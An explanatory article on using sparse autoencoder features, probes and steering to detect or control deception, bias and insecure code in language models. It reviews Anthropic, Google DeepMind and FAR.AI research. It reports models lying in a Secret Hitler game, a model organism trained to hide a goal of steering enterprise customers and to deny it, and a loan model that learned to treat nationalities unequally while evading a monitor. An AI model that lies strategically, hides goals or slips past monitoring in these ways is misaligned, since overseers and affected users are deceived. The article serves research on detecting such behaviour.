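# Can interpretability features for deception and bias help companies control AI models?

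## What a feature is, and what was found in 2024

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, turns input text into output text through many layers of arithmetic. Most of the numbers in that arithmetic are set during training rather than chosen by engineers, so the people who build a model can read every number in it and still not know why it gave a particular answer. In the past few years researchers have found patterns among the numbers that match concepts a person would recognise, including deception, gender bias and insecure code, and in some cases they have changed a model's output by altering those patterns.

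Companies that sell AI models or build products on them want to know when a model misleads a customer, stop it from treating men and women differently, and prove to a regulator that they have done both. Patterns inside the model might help with all three. But a company needs separate evidence that a pattern exists, that it tracks or causes a behaviour, and that the company can use it to govern a deployed system. Evidence for one of these claims is easy to mistake for evidence for the next.

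### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. At every layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, thousands in a large model, and this list is the token's activation at that layer. The positions in the list don't each hold one concept, so the amount of "deception" can't be read from a single number. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, explained when it announced its 2024 results that each concept spreads over many neurons (the individual units of the network) and that each neuron takes part in many concepts. In a guide to those results for policymakers, Ryzhenkov and Volkov of the research group Palisade Research give the example of a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

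Directions are more likely than single positions to correspond to concepts. A direction is a fixed set of proportions among the numbers. For example, the first number might rise by two for every one that the second falls. An early example of a direction that matches a concept comes from word2vec, a 2013 system that gave each word its own list of numbers. The step from "man" to "woman" also led from "king" to "queen", so a single direction represented gender. From here on, "feature" means a direction in the space of activations that appears to stand for one concept.

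The superposition hypothesis is the usual explanation for how a list of numbers can hold more concepts than it has positions. Under this hypothesis, the model uses directions that are almost perpendicular to one another, which works because only a few concepts are present at any moment. For example, an activation of just two numbers can hold three features if their directions are spaced evenly around a circle: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, one multiplies the activation by the feature's direction, position by position, and adds up the results. If only A is present, at strength 2, the activation is (2, 0) and the readings are 2 for A and −1 for each of the others. Treating negative readings as zero gives exactly the right answer. If A and B are both present at strength 2, the activation is (1, 1.74) and the readings are about 1, 1 and −2, which identifies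 the right two features but at half their true strength. If all three are present at equal strength, they cancel to (0, 0), and the readings are the same as if none were present.

So the scheme works as long as few features are active at once. With thousands of numbers instead of two, a great many directions can be nearly perpendicular to one another, and they interfere much less.

### The sparse autoencoder

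A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network designed to undo this mixing. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, which it learns during training. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs on the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model.

The encoder takes an activation $\mathbf{x}$ and computes a strength $f_i$ for every feature $i$ in the dictionary:

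$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \max\left(0,\ \mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $b_i$ are learned numbers, and taking the maximum with zero throws away negative readings, just as in the toy case. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from those strengths, where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $\mathbf{c}$ is a constant offset:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

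Training adjusts all the learned numbers so as to make the following loss small, on average, over a large collection of activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which multiplies each feature's strength by $\lambda$ and by $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$, the length of the feature's direction. Without the factor $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$, the network could reduce the penalty to almost zero by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

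The toy case also shows what the penalty does. The activation (2, 0) equals 2A. But B and C add up to (−1, 0), so it also equals 3A + B + C. Both versions rebuild the activation perfectly. The first costs 2λ and the second 5λ, so training favours the account with one active feature. This preference for short accounts is all the method has to go on, since nothing in the loss refers to meaning. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged as much: they wanted interpretable features, they optimised a proxy for them, and they had no ground truth to check the proxy against. (Other methods have since replaced or supplemented the SAE, and the next section comes to them.)

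When training ends, the features are numbered but not named. Another language model usually names each one by writing a short description of what the texts on which it is most active have in common. This description, called the feature label, is a guess about what the feature represents. It is often a good guess, but the rest of the work depends on how researchers check it.

### Probes, steering and how to score a detector

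An SAE can produce a feature about lying without labelled examples of lying. A probe, by contrast, is a classifier that researchers train on labelled activations to detect whether some property is present. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum of the activation's values and compares it with a cut-off. Suppose training a probe to detect lies has produced the weights (0.5, 2, 1) and a cut-off of 2. An activation of (0.2, 1.5, −0.3) scores 0.1 + 3.0 − 0.3 = 2.8, so the probe flags it as a lie. An activation of (1.0, 0.4, 0.2) scores 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.5, so the probe does not flag it.

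Steering means changing a model's activations along a chosen direction while it runs, to change its output. If the direction is (0, 1, 0) and the chosen amount is 3, the activation (0.2, 1.5, −0.3) becomes (0.2, 4.5, −0.3), and the later layers use the new values. Templeton and colleagues used a variant called clamping, which holds a feature at a fixed strength whatever the text. If the highest strength observed for a feature is 4, clamping it to five times its maximum means holding it at 20. An off-target effect is any change in behaviour that the person steering did not intend.

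Detectors are often judged by their recall, the share of real cases they flag, and their false-positive rate, the share of innocent cases they flag. Suppose a probe scores three lies at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four honest replies at 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If it flags every reply that scores above 0.5, it catches two of the three lies, a recall of 67%, and wrongly flags one of the four honest replies, a false-positive rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes the false positive without missing any more lies. With a threshold of 0.35, the probe catches all three lies but wrongly flags one honest reply again.

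AUROC measures how well the scores rank cases, without depending on a particular alarm level. It is the chance that a random real case scores higher than a random innocent one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Here the lie scores higher in eleven of the twelve pairs of a lie and an honest reply, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. In the remaining pair, the lie scores 0.4 and the honest reply 0.6.

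A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless as an alarm if the behaviour it detects is rare. If 100 of 100,000 replies are lies, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 90 lies but also flags 999 honest replies, so about eleven in twelve alarms are false.

### Scaling Monosemanticity

Templeton and colleagues published their paper on 21 May 2024. It can look newer than it is because it reached a preprint server only in May 2026. The model it studied, Claude 3 Sonnet, dates from March 2024 and belongs to a much earlier generation. The paper matters here because it applied the SAE, which had worked on a one-layer toy model eight months before, to a model that customers were using, and because its examples still shape what people expect from the method.

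The team read activations at one point halfway through the model, partly because this took less computation and partly because they expected abstract concepts to show up there. They trained three dictionaries, of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the real ones, leaving up to 35% unexplained. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left roughly 12 million working features.

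To check whether the labels fit, the team had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about a thousand activations for each of four features with simple meanings, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Text that strongly activated a feature was consistently about the labelled concept. Weak activations matched the label less well, and the bridge feature also responded to other San Francisco landmarks. The team used the term specificity for how reliably the concept is present when its feature is active. They found it harder to measure how reliably a feature is active when its concept is present, and left that to future work. This unmeasured quantity is close to recall, which anyone hoping to use a feature as an alarm would need to know.

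The dictionaries were too big to read through, so the team searched them using prompts about a concept. They kept the features that were active on all of these prompts and discarded those that were also active on unrelated prompts. Then they clamped the candidates. At every token, they split the activation into the part that the SAE could rebuild and a leftover, changed one feature in the rebuilt part, and added the leftover back unchanged. Four of the resulting demonstrations are relevant to controlling models.

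One feature is active on code with security holes and also on pictures of people getting past security measures. Given a prompt to write a short C program that copies a string, the normal model wrote one that reserved enough memory for the text and its end marker, then released the memory afterwards. With the feature set to five times its maximum, the model wrote a program that reserved one byte too few, so the copy ran past the end of its space, a classic security flaw called a buffer overflow. The program also never released the memory, and a developer skimming it could easily miss both errors.

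A second feature is active on discussions of gender imbalance in professions. Asked to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and", the normal model offered five endings, three with "she" and two with "he". At five times its maximum, the model answered that the sentence typically takes a feminine pronoun, gave only feminine examples, and added that nursing has historically been a female-dominated profession and that the usage is an example of gender stereotyping. The label reads "gender bias awareness", and the result is awkward for anyone who would like a dial for fairness. Turning up awareness of bias made the pronouns more stereotyped and the commentary on stereotypes more explicit, both at once. It isn't obvious from this example which way a company should turn it. (Anthropic later measured bias features across many questions, a test that belongs with the evidence on steering.)

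The third case is a feature for secrecy. With this feature set to five times its maximum and a scratchpad for its reasoning, the model wrote a plan to lie to the user and keep a secret. But the texts that activate the feature most include ones about covert operations and about wanting to donate under a pseudonym. The feature represents secrecy or discretion in general, so an alarm built on it would presumably go off for innocent kinds as well as harmful ones.

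The last example comes closest to what a company would want. The team asked the model to forget a word. A model of this type can't do that, because the word stays in the text it is processing, but by default the model said it had. The researchers looked at the features active just before the reply and noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas, which is most active on texts about people in a quandary. When they clamped it to twice its maximum, the model gave the word and explained that it could not really forget. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

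The result is striking but narrow, because it rests on a single prompt that the team picked for reliably producing a false answer. Nobody reported how often the conflict feature is active when the model is being truthful, and the feature has no measured recall or false-positive rate. Its label also doesn't mention deception. Templeton and colleagues reasonably count this as a strength of the method, because they would not have thought to look for inner conflict in advance. But a company relying on labels alone would have searched for "deception" and missed this feature.

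A further limit of all four cases is that clamping shows what a feature can do to the model when forced, but is weaker evidence about what the feature does in normal use. The team found that interesting results usually required strengths beyond any the feature reaches on ordinary text, generally up to ten times its maximum in either direction. At around a hundred times, the output collapsed into repetition. When the team clamped a hatred feature to twenty times its maximum, the model produced racist abuse mixed with self-reproach, but they noted that it would not necessarily write such things unforced.

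Separate evidence suggests that how strongly a feature is active is a poor guide to how much it affects the model's answer. To finish a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the model needs to work out that he played in Los Angeles, which is in California. The team switched off each active feature in turn and measured the effect on the answer. The Los Angeles Lakers feature had one of the five largest effects, but it ranked only 70th by how strongly it was active. Across this prompt and one other, the correlation between how strongly a feature was active and its effect on the answer was 0.12. Someone who reports the most active features as the model's reasons will therefore often be wrong.

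A few days after the paper came out, Anthropic let the public try steering for 24 hours, using a version of Claude with the Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. The company stressed that it had not added an instruction to the prompt or retrained the model. When asked how to spend ten dollars, this version recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic described the change as precise and surgical. It did target the concept precisely, but its effect on behaviour was broad, since the bridge turned up in answers to most questions, relevant or not. In a product, this would count as a massive off-target effect.

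The team tested whether a simpler method could steer the model as well as features do. They took seven concepts on which feature steering had already worked and built a direction for each from one or two examples, by subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it. These directions worked about as well as features for gender bias and agreement, but failed for secrecy, sycophancy, code errors and two others. The comparison favours features because it included only concepts where features had succeeded, so the simpler method could at best match them. The team notes that simpler methods might match or beat features if given more than a couple of examples. A company that already knows which behaviour it is worried about can usually collect more than two.

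"Scaling Monosemanticity" states that it does not show that any of the features is useful for safety, only that many plausibly could be. It also distinguishes between knowing about lies, being able to lie, and lying. This distinction is needed because the labels on the deception features describe topics, such as people fooling others or institutions misleading the public. A model needs these features to summarise a fraud trial or warn a customer about a scam.

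The dictionary was also far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept got its own feature depended heavily on how often it appeared in the training text. The team estimated that capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary of around a billion working features. They thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full set, and that finding one by the same method would take more computing than training the model had. The dictionary's training text also left out the chat format in which customers use the model. These gaps make the absence of a "deception" feature on a reply poor evidence of honesty, though they don't make the features that were found less real.

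The reception was more hopeful than the paper. Axios, in *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024), wrote that AI programs might someday be much easier to understand and control. Ryzhenkov and Volkov expected features to make models easier to adapt within one or two years, possibly without a dataset of training examples. Casper (2024), who had published ten predictions about the paper some two weeks before it came out, called its experiments brilliant but thought the paper fell short of his expectations.

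### Four jobs that go by the name of control

"Control" can mean at least four jobs, and a method that is good at one may not help with another. In 2024, Anthropic hoped that features could help monitor models for deception, steer them away from bias, remove dangerous knowledge, and provide a "test set for safety" that finds problems ordinary testing has missed.

The demonstrations most closely resemble the task of changing a model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* raised the possibility of doing this very precisely by amplifying or dampening features. A handful of before-and-after pairs cannot show how large the intended change is over many prompts, what else changes with it, or whether rewriting the instructions or retraining the model would work as well for less money. A company would need to know all three before relying on this method.

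A detector only has to flag a behaviour, without changing the model's output, but it must do so on real traffic, with known recall and a false-positive rate low enough for people to investigate the flags. A feature can steer a model reliably but detect a behaviour poorly, or detect it well without influencing what the model does.

In an audit before release, examiners look for faults that nobody has described yet. The internal-conflict feature suggests that a dictionary has an advantage here, because it needs no labelled examples. Even an incomplete dictionary can lead to a valuable finding. But completeness matters more in an audit than in the other jobs, because a clean result is reassuring only to the extent that the search was thorough.

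Whether outsiders have grounds for trust depends on who can check the work. The method requires the model's weights, the full set of numbers it has learned, so Ryzhenkov and Volkov point out that people who can reach a private model only through the company's interface can't use it. Anthropic built Claude 3 Sonnet, trained the dictionary, chose the examples and used another of its own models to grade the labels. A customer or regulator could read the results and browse the published features, but couldn't rerun the experiments without the weights.

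## Defining the behaviour and finding a signal that tracks it

A company can't calculate a detector's recall until it has decided which cases count as the behaviour it wants to detect. A feature label such as "deception" names a topic, but the company wants to control what the model does in a particular exchange. A company that starts from a list of labels can easily mistake a label for a definition of the behaviour and skip this decision.

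### Topic and conduct

A feature that responds to the topic of deception would flag some honest replies and miss some lies. If a customer asks an insurer's chatbot how to recognise a fraudulent broker, a good reply will discuss deception, so the feature would flag it. Suppose another customer asks whether their policy covers flooding, and the chatbot has the policy text, which excludes it. The reply "Yes, you're covered" may well be a lie, but the feature would miss it because the reply doesn't mention deceit.

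The gap is wider for gender bias, because unequal treatment usually doesn't show in a single reply. A model that writes a curt summary of a woman's loan application may write equally curt ones for men. To find out, someone has to change only the applicant's gender and compare the results, so the label applies to a pair of outputs or a whole set of decisions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a loan model from an earlier experiment by Farquhar and colleagues. The model summarised applications, and a second copy made decisions from the summaries. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically. These summaries treat people unequally without discussing bias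 or naming a nationality, so a feature for discussions of bias would probably stay inactive on them.

Vulnerable code is the easiest of the three to label, since a test can often show whether code is vulnerable. A program that reserves one byte too few is unsafe whatever the reason. But the same flaw can appear in a security review that points it out, a lesson that prints a flawed example on request, or a product update, and the company wants to stop only the update. The company also has to decide whether honest mistakes count. If the model doesn't internally represent the flaw as a flaw, an internal detector has nothing to detect, and an ordinary code scanner is the better tool.

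A usable definition specifies the behaviour, the innocent cases that resemble it, and the evidence that distinguishes the two. For code, that evidence can be a failed test, and for unequal treatment, it can be a comparison of matched cases. For deception, it has to show what the model believes, which is much harder to establish.

### Why deception is hard to label

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. They argue that researchers can't yet test a detector for it because they lack a set of replies that they can confidently sort into deceptive and honest.

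Misleading behaviour can be a reflex. A stick insect's body fools predators without the insect deciding anything, and an opossum plays dead when it feels threatened. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs to influence what the opponent believes. To tell a strategy from a reflex, an observer has to vary the circumstances. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have learned only that whining gets it outside. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, habit becomes the likelier explanation. The loan model could fit either description, and Smith and colleagues guess that it had picked up a habit because its training was so narrow. The applicant loses the loan either way, so a bank would do well to define the fault as unequal treatment, which it can measure, and leave open whether the model was also deceiving anyone.

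Role-play can also be mistaken for deception. MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. The prompt refers to an incident that nobody else knows about, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, assured him that they were, but it wrote the reply as a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and voice. This would count as dishonest on MASK, but the model may have been doing something similar to an actor, who doesn't deceive the audience by speaking false lines. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to write such prompts, it very often named AI safety or machine learning researchers, an answer it seldom gave for prompts from real products. They note that related questions about whether a prompt is realistic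 may themselves make the model notice that it is artificial.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Researchers often establish a belief in one conversation and then count a contradiction in another as a lie. But when Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found the model very hard to talk out of the claim. By contrast, in the MASK scenarios, a simple request to stop role-playing almost always got the model to return to its real identity. Smith and colleagues infer that the Qwen prompt changed the model's belief about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest answer.

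Observers can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, and work out from its actions what it believes. Researchers studying a language model are unsure of both its goals and its beliefs, and in a plain conversation they also have no actions to compare with its words. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about studying agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools, because an agent may do something that contradicts what it tells its user.

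These difficulties matter more to a laboratory that fears a scheming model than to a company that wants its sales assistant to stop making false claims. Smith and colleagues make the same point about flattery, which developers can measure from a model's outputs and reduce with ordinary training. The company can ignore whether the model intends to deceive if it finds a narrower target it can label.

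### The knowing falsehood

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, propose such a target. Their work comes from the research organisation FAR.AI, and it aims to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements that a model makes although it believes them to be false. Let $r$ be the model's last reply, $\mathcal{S}$ the set of statements that the reply asserts, and $C$ everything that comes before it, including any written reasoning. The reply contains a knowing falsehood for model $M$ if

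$$\exists\, s \in \mathcal{S}:\ \mathrm{Bel}_M(\neg s \mid C)$$

A reply is a knowing falsehood if it asserts at least one statement that the model, given the context, believes to be false. The definition doesn't depend on the model's intent or on whether the statement is actually false. If a model believes that a shop closes at five and tells a customer that it closes at six, the reply is a knowing falsehood even if the shop does close at six. Sincere mistakes don't count, and neither do true but misleading statements, such as an accurate price quoted without mentioning a fee. A company worried about such omissions needs another definition to cover them.

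This definition depends on what the model believes, and Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three kinds of evidence for that. The simplest is contextual evidence. For example, if a stock database returns "none left" during the conversation, they take the model to believe it, so a reply offering the item for sale counts as a knowing falsehood.

Researchers use neutral elicitation when something in the context gives the model a reason to answer falsely. They remove that pressure, change as little else as possible, and ask again. In one test, one team asked the model each multiple-choice question ten times without pressure and kept the question only if all ten answers agreed. Then they added a hint that pointed to a different answer. If the model switched, they counted its new answer as a knowing falsehood.

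The last kind is a training-instilled belief, a fact the model had to absorb to predict some of its training text as well as it did. Researchers instill beliefs this way to build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault. For example, they can train a model to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it.

Hollinsworth and colleagues call a falsehood contextual when the conversation contains the evidence of what the model believes, and introspective when it doesn't. An insurer that keeps its chatbot's conversations and the policy documents the chatbot consulted could label contextual falsehoods from those records, and the labels would still apply if it switched to another competent model. Introspective falsehoods can't be labelled from the transcript alone, because two models can give the same denial of a hidden goal when only one of them has the goal. Labelling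 these requires experiments on the model itself or knowledge of how its developers trained it.

To make many contextual falsehoods, the team often took an exchange with a known honest or deceptive answer and added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" Replying "No" is false after an honest answer, and replying "Yes" is false after a deceptive one. Pairing each kind of first answer with both replies keeps a probe from succeeding just by detecting "Yes". The full dataset holds 163,016 transcripts, and the team used another language model to estimate that about 0.74% are mislabelled. Most of the conversations are artificial and only 5.5% contain written reasoning, but probes trained on them still did well on tests of sabotage by agents.

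The narrower target avoids only some of Google DeepMind's objections. Smith and colleagues had already considered it and noted that it's unclear whether false lines in a role-play are knowing falsehoods. Prompts can also still change a model's beliefs. One of the FAR.AI model organisms steers enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and denies doing so, but behaves normally with free users. A probe flagged 94% of its denials of this goal when it was told that the user was an enterprise customer, but only 2% of similar denials when it was told that the user was on the free tier. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model, in its free-tier role, doesn't believe it has the goal. This is plausible, because training had kept its free-tier behaviour close to that of the original model. But the low rate could also mean that the probe missed lies, so this kind of explanation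 needs support from something other than the probe.

### Whether there is anything to find

Even with perfect labels, an internal detector works only if deceptive replies share something inside the model that honest replies lack. Smith and colleagues show how this could fail by imagining a model that is just an enormous table, with a stored reply for every question. Some of the replies would be deceptive by any outside standard, and a person who knew the right answers could catch them. But the model retrieves every reply in the same way, so a classifier trained on some of the deceptive replies would find no pattern to help it recognise the rest.

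No real model is such a table, and one that could survive close questioning would need an astronomical amount of memory. A more realistic example is a chess program that picks its moves by searching through possible continuations. It may play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way so that another can strike, so often that its opponents plan for them. Yet it needn't contain any part that represents discovered attacks, because the search finds each one separately. Deception could similarly be a regular pattern in a model's behaviour without having a common cause inside the model.

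A detector would be easiest to build if one feature were active whenever the model lied. That feature could cause the lie or be a by-product of it, such as a feature for false statements. Current models also usually write down their intention to deceive before they carry out a complicated plan, which gives a shared sign outside the activations, but Smith and colleagues don't expect that to last in more capable models. They consider it an open empirical question whether different kinds of deception share an internal mechanism, and by default they expect reflex-like forms to run on separate mechanisms. A company can learn something about this by training a detector on some kinds of lie and testing it on others. If the detector fails, the company may need several detectors for what it defines as one behaviour in its policy.

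### Searching for a feature

The search for a feature starts with two sets of texts, positive examples that show the conduct and negative examples that don't. Then it ranks the features by how differently they respond. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, scored feature $i$ by the difference between its average strengths on the positive set $T_1$ and the negative set $T_0$:

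$$\Delta_i = \left|\frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{j \in T_1} f_i(\mathbf{x}_j) - \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{j \in T_0} f_i(\mathbf{x}_j)\right|$$

Suppose one feature has strengths of 4, 3 and 5 on three false replies and 0, 1 and 2 on three accurate ones. Its averages are 4 and 1, so it scores 3. A second feature has strengths of 9, 9 and 9 on the false replies and 10, 8 and 9 on the accurate ones. It is far more active, but both its averages are 9, so it scores 0 and is filtered out. This filtering matters because the most active features on a false reply may just reflect its subject, language or format.

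Interpretability researchers at Anthropic often start with a transcript in which a model behaves worryingly. They identify the important features active in it and may then use those features as probes on other transcripts, as Der, Kamath and Thompson describe in *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders*.

A feature can rank highly by tracking any difference between the two sets, even one unrelated to the behaviour. When a Google DeepMind team wanted to detect harmful requests, they took harmful examples from one dataset and harmless ones from another. One of the best features for telling them apart responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar problem in a dataset of human and AI writing. A feature that responds mainly to full stops and other punctuation reached an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI texts were more likely to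 end in a full stop. If a company took all its examples of lies from role-play and all its honest replies from customer service, a feature for fiction would probably rank highest.

In a small sample, a feature can also separate lies from honest replies by chance. With ten of each, there are 184,756 ways to choose which ten replies score highest. If each feature in a dictionary of a million ranked the replies at random, about five would put all the lies on top. With five of each, about 4,000 would. Real features aren't independent random rankings, but the calculation shows why the examples used to choose a feature can't also be used to test it.

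The next step is to read the labels of the surviving features, but a label can obscure what a feature detects or make it seem more general than it is. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified Italian subjects with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Anyone searching the labels for Italy would have missed it. Another feature, labelled as mentions of living rooms, matched its label with an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French translations. When the team translated "living room" into 15 languages, the feature responded most strongly to the English phrase and not at all to the French one.

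Researchers can then check whether a feature contributes to the model's output, which they can't tell from its label alone. Attribution methods estimate how far an answer depends on a given feature. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, where its interpretability team publishes its work, describes ten groups of three to five features with similar-looking descriptions. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when researchers turned it down. For a prompt asking the colour of a sapphire, three features all looked as if they might be about blue until researchers inspected them more closely. A feature that merely accompanies the conduct can be enough to detect it, but explaining why the model did something, or changing what it does, requires a feature that contributes to the output.

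The held-out cases in the final test need to differ from the search examples in the ways that real use will, for instance in language, product or kind of lie. Testing the living-room feature on more English sentences would have confirmed the mistake.

### Features labelled as deception during actual lies

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when researchers skip most of this procedure and rely on the labels. They wrote a game based on *Secret Hitler*, in which players belong to hidden factions. The model receives an invented record of play up to the sixth round and learns that it is the secret leader of the Fascists. The other players demand to know its faction. A law in the game forbids lying, but nothing enforces it, and the prompt tells the model that winning is its only concern. All 38 models tested lied at least once. This doesn't show how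 often they would lie, because some models had only two trials. Grok 3 lied in two of ten.

The team then examined Gemma 2, a small Google model, using Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the lies. Of the features the team expected to see, only one, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. That feature might be just as active when a player tells the truth, because the game is about secret identities.

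They also tried to stop the lies by steering. In this version the factions were Snails and Slugs, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B played the Slugmaster. The team searched for features with labels about deception, found more than a hundred, and adjusted them using a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. Even with the features at their lowest setting, the model kept claiming to be a Snail. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning them. So the tool could suppress a topic but not the deceptive behaviour that the labels seemed to describe.

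DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The role-play problem also applies fully here, since a model that treats the exchange as a game might not activate a feature for betrayal. Still, the model is given its faction in the context and states the opposite in its reply, which is close to the FAR.AI definition of a contextual falsehood. The experiment is therefore fair evidence against choosing a deception detector by its label. It's much weaker evidence that the lies leave no trace in the activations, because the team didn't train a probe on them.

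A second experiment by the same team gave a more hopeful result. They wrote 149 prompts that tempted a Llama model to trade on inside information, and sorted the responses by whether the model made a trade, found one but didn't make it, or refused. When they compared the average strength of all the features, without selecting them by label, trades and refusals formed visibly different clusters. But the features that differed most had labels such as "securities market regulation", "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns". A response that places a trade contains more text about trading than one that declines, so topic could account for much of the separation. Making the trade also isn't in itself a lie. The paper doesn't report accuracy on new cases, which would be needed to assess a detector.

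### Features, probes and neurons compared

If labels aren't enough and the company has to collect examples anyway, it could use them to train a probe directly. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, the Google DeepMind team that found the question-mark feature, reported a comparison of SAE features and direct probes for detecting harmful requests. They expected SAE features to do better on unfamiliar data, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn coincidental patterns in the training set.

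The team used 4,046 training examples, many of them disguised with jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get a model past its safety training. They also put harmful text inside innocent tasks, such as counting its words, so that a detector couldn't rely on alarming vocabulary. The 3,850 examples in the final test came from other datasets and included jailbreaks and innocent tasks that were absent from training. An ordinary linear probe scored an AUROC of 0.999 on them. The best single SAE feature didn't fit the training examples well. Combinations of about twenty features did, but they lost more accuracy than the ordinary probe when the data changed. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

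This is partly because an SAE discards information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructed activations had an AUROC 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar data than one trained on the original activations. The team also suggests that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the concepts the model uses, or that the SAEs may not have learned those concepts cleanly. After this project and similar findings elsewhere, the team made basic SAE research a lower priority. They also had doubts about related methods such as transcoders, which approximate the computation in a layer, and crosscoders, which can read several layers together.

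Harmful intent is only one behaviour, and it is a property of the user's text. Kantamneni and colleagues tested 113 classification tasks on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main results on a Llama model. They asked whether adding SAE probes would help a practitioner who has five standard kinds of classifier, picks the one with the best validation score and then applies it to a separate test set. The practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding SAE probes gave no average gain even with as few as two training examples, or when one class made up only 5% of the data. SAE probes also did worse in direct comparisons where some labels were wrong or where the test data differed from the training data.

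An earlier Anthropic experiment found a slight advantage for SAEs on a single dataset by taking each feature's highest value across the whole text rather than its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of tasks that SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. Then they gave the ordinary probes a better way to combine tokens, and the share fell to 8.7%. In a follow-up post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels recall that promising SAE results repeatedly vanished once they had built a strong enough alternative. Across eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, later ones did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

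Single neurons are the oldest of the three candidates and the easiest to obtain, because they are already part of the model. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues trained probes that could use only a limited number of neurons. By setting the limit to one, they located individual neurons that were highly relevant to particular concepts. SAEs were designed to separate concepts that are mixed together in neurons, but they don't always do better. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a study by Chaudhary and Geiger in which SAE features were worse than neurons at separating geographical facts.

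| Signal | Labelled data needed | Readability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE feature | None to build the dictionary, some to choose and test a feature | Has a short label, which may be wrong or too broad | Usually below a probe, especially on unfamiliar data |
| Supervised probe | Examples with and without the conduct | No label of its own, though one can inspect the texts that score highest | Usually the best of the three where good examples exist |
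| Single neuron | None to obtain it, some to choose and test it | Often responds to several unrelated things | Good for some concepts, with little evidence on deception |

These results favour a probe when a company can define the behaviour and give examples of it. Probes also need little compute, since the simplest kind adds one weighted sum to what the model already calculates, whereas an SAE must first be trained, which takes considerable compute.

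### When nobody knows what to look for

A probe can't be trained to detect a fault that nobody has thought of. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs have a mixed record because their strength is discovering unknown concepts, and the negative results come from tasks in which researchers acted on concepts they already knew.

The negative studies partly support this view. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues doubt they would have noticed the question marks using only linear probes, unless they had read the data themselves. Fixing the problem also improved the probe that later beat the SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature for ungrammatical text whose activations repeatedly conflicted with the labels in a standard grammar dataset. Many of these sentences really were ungrammatical, and a vote among three language models suggested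 that about a quarter of the labels were wrong. Both studies discovered problems in the data that an ordinary classifier could also have revealed, as Kantamneni and colleagues showed when they later used one to find the same mislabelled sentences. The SAE's advantage was that it presented the problem in a form people could read before they knew what to look for.

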